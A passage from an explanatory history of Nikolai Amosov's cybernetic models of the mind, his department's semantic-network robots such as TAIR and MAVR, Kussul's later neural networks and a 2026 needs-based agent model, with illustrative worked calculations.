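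His account of instilled feelings shows why this would be difficult. In people, training can override inborn programs, and Amosov considers this ability the basis of society. A machine built on the same plan could learn to override the feelings its designers had given it. To prevent this, the designers would have to protect some of its original programs from training, which would make it less able to learn as people do.

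## From hypothesis to networks and robots

Amosov wanted working models of the mind because he thought people could not control what they did not understand. He opens his 1968 booklet with illness, child-rearing and social relations, and attributes the troubles in all three to people's inability to control complex systems. Engineers control machines fully because they can rebuild them from scratch. Nobody can do that with a body or a mind, and Amosov thought both were too complex for people to understand without help, which he hoped computers would provide.

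### Heuristic modelling

In heuristic modelling, Amosov's method, modellers start from best guesses and correct them step by step. They list the parts of the system, decide which parts affect which, and estimate the quantities that nobody has measured. A computer program then shows how the parts change when something outside acts on the system.

The modeller can choose how much detail to include. Amosov treats each element of a model as a "black box", meaning that the modeller specifies how it affects other elements and ignores what is inside it. An element can be a cell in a model of the body or a person in a model of society. In a model of thinking, an element can stand for "wolf" even though nobody knows which neurons a real brain uses to recognise a wolf.

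The method's weakness is that it requires so many guesses. A network of 50 elements, with a link in each direction between every pair, has 2,450 link strengths. If the modeller adjusts them to match twenty observations of behaviour, many different settings will match all twenty, so a good match is poor evidence that the structure is right. A better test is to fix the settings and then run the model in a situation the modeller did not use to choose them.

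### The M-network

Each node in the department's artificial network, the M-network, is a whole model. One node may stand for an object, another for a feeling and another for an action. Excitation spreads along the links between nodes, and SUT selects among them.

An M-network is a kind of semantic network, a set of concepts joined by meaningful links. Its nodes become more or less active, and the pattern of activity determines what happens next. Many other semantic networks are passive stores that a separate program searches for answers.

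A simple rule can illustrate how such a network might steer a robot. The formulas and numbers here are invented and are not the department's own. Let *E*ᵢ be the excitation of node *i*, *S*ᵢ the input it receives directly from the sensors, and *w*ⱼᵢ the strength of the link from node *j* to node *i*. Then:

*E*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*E*ⱼ

Suppose that a robot has a bench in front of it and a target beyond the bench, slightly to the left. The sensors excite "obstacle ahead" to 0.9 and "target on the left" to 0.6. The obstacle node has a link of 0.5 to "turn left" and a link of 0.6 to "turn right". The target node has a link of 0.3 to "turn left". The two actions therefore receive:

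turn left = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63  
turn right = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

If both nodes drove the wheels, their commands would almost cancel out and the robot would roll into the bench. It has to choose one turn, even a slightly worse one. SUT applies the rule from the wolf example, adding 0.2 to the winner and subtracting 0.3 from the loser. This gives 0.83 for left and 0.24 for right, so the robot turns left.

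This works only if SUT compares the two actions with each other. A single SUT for the whole network would amplify "obstacle ahead", the most excited node, and lower both turns by 0.3, so they would still be only 0.09 apart. The designer needs either a separate competition among actions or a second step in which SUT moves from the obstacle to a response.

In Amosov's theory, links become easier to pass with use. One way to write this is to add to each link a tenth of the product of the excitations at its two ends:

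new *w*ⱼᵢ = *w*ⱼᵢ + 0.1 × *E*ⱼ × *E*ᵢ

After one left turn, the obstacle's link to "turn left" rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, while its link to "turn right" rises only from 0.6 to 0.62. The target's link rises from 0.3 to 0.35. If the robot meets the same scene again, "turn left" starts at about 0.73 and "turn right" at 0.56, so the gap between them has nearly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.17.

The gap grows in the same way even if the left turn takes the robot into a ditch. If the network learns only by use, whatever it happens to do first becomes a habit. To learn from mistakes, it also needs a signal of success or failure, which Amosov's centres of the pleasant and the unpleasant could supply.

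Designers assign a meaning to each node in an M-network, but not to each unit in most neural networks today. Training adjusts the links in those networks, and the representation of a bench may be spread over thousands of units that also help to represent other things. An M-network is easier to inspect, since anyone can see that "obstacle ahead" is active and "turn left" has been selected. It also suits heuristic modelling, because an expert can judge how strongly danger should excite fear but not the right value for an unlabelled link. However, designers must decide in advance what the nodes stand for. If the robot meets a pond and has no node for water, strengthening the links between existing nodes will not create one.

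### Simulated automata and semantic networks

The department tried out its ideas in simulation before it built robots. Amosov, Kasatkin, Kasatkina and Talaev described simulated automata in their 1973 book *Automata and Intelligent Behavior. Experience in Simulation*. An automaton here is a system that receives signals from its surroundings and responds according to its own program. Amosov still cited the book in 1979, when he wrote about the evolution of intellect.

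In the same year, Amosov and colleagues described their semantic networks for planning, decision making and evaluation, along with some experiments. These tasks go well beyond recognition by levels. In Amosov's theory, evaluating a situation requires feelings, and planning requires a way to try out actions without performing them. They also proposed a model of how complex concepts form. Forming a complex concept requires a new node on a higher level, which the link-strengthening rule above cannot create.

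Simulation suits this work because a researcher can change one link, rerun the automaton in the same situation and see what difference the change makes. But the researcher also designs the surroundings, so a simulated obstacle has only the properties the researcher gave it, and these are likely to be ones the automaton can detect. Good behaviour in simulation shows that the parts can work together, but not that they can cope with a real park.

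Two years later the group presented two papers at the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi. *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independent Control* (Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina, 1975) is about using semantic networks in robots that control themselves. Kasatkin and Kasatkina continued with questions of knowledge, such as how a robot could represent relations between things, compress the description of a scene, and use a model of itself. Such a self-model resembles the program of "I" in Amosov's account of consciousness.

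In the other paper, *Transport Robot with Network Control System*, Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko (1975) proposed a network to control the movement of an actual machine, the Transport Automatic Integral Robot (TAIR), in a real environment. They described the network's input data and general structure, and planned further work to refine it.

### TAIR

Ernst Kussul (1938–2023), a neural-network researcher in the department, started and led the robot work. According to the department's history in *1972-5*, Amosov at first strongly objected to it as a digression into hardware, but his colleagues reassured him. They were looking for practical results as neural cybernetics approached a crisis. Kussul later succeeded Amosov as head of the department.

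The department built TAIR between 1972 and 1975. According to the department's history, it was the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union. TAIR was a motorised three-wheeled cart with touch sensors and a rangefinder, which measured the distance to objects. A rangefinder can detect a tree before the cart reaches it, and a touch sensor can detect, on contact, an obstacle that the rangefinder has missed.

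TAIR's network was a physical circuit in which each node was a small transistor circuit and each link was a resistor. A lower resistance lets more current through and so makes a stronger link. All the nodes can work at once, and the cart does not need a connection to an external computer. But an ordinary resistor has a fixed value, so experience cannot strengthen the link, and somebody has to replace the resistor to change it.

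The researchers tested TAIR in the park beside Amosov's heart clinic, which then housed the department. They gave the robot the coordinates of a point, and it had to get there without hitting people, trees or benches. The robot moved purposefully in natural surroundings and avoided obstacles. The researchers made a short film about TAIR and showed it at the Tbilisi conference.

The department concluded from the tests that a network built in hardware could, in principle, control a fully autonomous robot, but that dealing with natural surroundings was complicated and would require a trainable network. The history gives no count of successful trips or collisions and no comparison with a simpler controller. The tests therefore show that the robot could do the task, but not how reliably, or whether the network did it better than a few fixed rules would have.

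The second lesson is evidence against fixed links more than against Amosov's theory, which already requires links that change with use. It also shows a limit of heuristic modelling, in which engineers set link strengths by judgement. They can do this when they can foresee the situations a robot will meet, but a public park contains too many combinations of people, trees and benches to foresee.

TAIR tested only part of the theory. Its task required recognition and action, two of the three parts in Amosov's scheme of a complex system, but not the third, the inner sphere of needs and feelings. People chose the destination, and the robot had no hunger, fear or curiosity that could make it go elsewhere. The history's description of TAIR also does not mention SUT. The robot had to choose one direction at a time, but a circuit can do that through direct inhibition between competing actions. TAIR's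 success is therefore weak evidence for a central selecting system and no evidence about feelings.

A small change to the task would have tested more. If the cart had measured its battery charge, a node for "hunger" could have become more excited as the charge fell and competed with the node for the destination. The researchers could have checked whether the robot broke off a trip at a sensible moment to recharge and whether it resumed the trip afterwards.

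### Later robots and neurocomputers

In 1979 the department built MALYSH to study how a robot with a neural network could learn. STAR followed in 1980–1981, and the researchers used it to work out control programs for a much larger transport robot based on a commercial truck loader.

Gol'tsev and Kussul' (1982), in *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network*, reported experiments with a laboratory mock-up. Its navigation system continuously updated the robot's coordinates. Much as in TAIR, an operator specified the destination and the robot chose the route, using a neuron-like network to steer past obstacles.

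The Soviet Ministry of Defence ordered the next robot, MAVR, and the department worked on it from 1984 to 1986. It had to move over rough ground. The designers protected the control circuits by putting them inside the robot's barrel-shaped wheels, and they added optical sensors alongside the rangefinders and touch sensors. The network processed the sensor data, a decision-making block chose a direction or another action, and motors carried it out. This sequence follows Amosov's path from recognition to action, but again the robot had no needs of its own.

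Party and government directives had encouraged robotics in the 1980s, but Soviet industry could not use such complicated devices effectively, and interest faded. MAVR was the department's last robot of this period. The researchers summarized the decade's work in *Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots* (1991), which Amosov edited and whose title refers to computers designed to run neural networks.

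The book also covers networks for expert systems, which are programs that use a specialist's knowledge to give advice. Specialists often find it hard to put their judgements into exact rules. The department's program VESTA helped them express these judgements as the structure of a neural network, which could then turn itself into a decision-support system. This is closer to heuristic modelling than the robots are, because it uses the expert's estimates for quantities that nobody has measured.

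In his own networks, Kussul moved away from giving each node a single meaning. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists several works by Kussul and his colleagues on "associative-projective neural networks", including a 1991 paper on recognising image textures with a neurocomputer of this type. Hyperdimensional computing represents each item as a pattern across very many elements.

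Suppose that a network of the newer kind has 10,000 units and represents "wolf" by one random set of 100 active units and "river" by another. On average, two such sets share only one unit. When both patterns are active, about 199 units are on, including all 100 for "wolf". An unrelated pattern would have only about two of its units on, so both items can still be identified. If ten of the wolf's units fail, the other ninety are enough to identify it, whereas an M-network that loses its wolf node loses the wolf altogether. But in the newer kind of network, nobody can tell what a single unit stands for by looking at it.

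### A recent model based on needs

The inner sphere that the robots lacked is central to *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026), a Russian proposal that treats the psyche as the operating system of a living or artificial agent. At any moment its state consists of needs, sensations and actions, which correspond closely to Amosov's inner sphere, "cognition" and models of action. Kolonin and Krykov do not cite Amosov, however, and the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them. They draw on other Russian and Soviet work, including Bekhterev's on the energy of the psyche, Simonov's on emotion, and Pyotr Anokhin's theory that organisms compare the result of an action with the result they expected.

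Each need has two numbers. The first, *x*, is its long-term importance to the agent, which may be built in or acquired through upbringing, much like Amosov's inborn and instilled feelings. The second, *y*, is how unsatisfied the need is now. Multiplying the two gives the agent's motivation to satisfy that need. After an action, the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in dissatisfaction, weighted by importance and added up over all the needs:

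*r* = Σ *x*(*y* before − *y* after)

A hypothetical robot has two needs, energy (*x* = 0.7) and novelty (*x* = 0.3). Its dissatisfaction is now 0.8 for energy and 0.9 for novelty. It can recharge or explore.

| Action | Energy dissatisfaction after | Novelty dissatisfaction after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39 |
| Explore | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.17 |

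Recharging has the higher learned value, but in one version of their rule, Kolonin and Krykov multiply the learned value of each possible next state by its probability. A robot that has learned these two values would explore instead if the charger worked only 40 per cent of the time, because recharging would then be worth 0.39 × 0.4 = 0.16. Amosov's procedure for choosing an action in imagination has no such step. The new model also learns from reward, whereas SUT only amplifies what is already active. In the new model, possible futures compete instead of thoughts.

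The experiment covered much less than the theory. An agent learned to play ping-pong alone, bouncing a ball off the opposite wall. It had four needs: to get positive feedback for returning the ball, to avoid negative feedback for missing it, to encounter new situations, and to predict what would happen. Kolonin and Krykov tracked all four but varied the importance of only the first two.

When the agent gave equal importance to positive and negative feedback, it learned more slowly, and under some conditions it never learned to play. Kolonin and Krykov explain that the negative feedback discouraged exploration by punishing the agent for trying new strategies. When positive feedback mattered more, the agent learned under every condition they tried. For Amosov's two centres, this suggests that the balance between the pleasant and the unpleasant affects whether an agent learns at all, as well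 as which action it prefers. A game with one ball and one racket cannot show whether the same balance would suit an agent with many conflicting needs.
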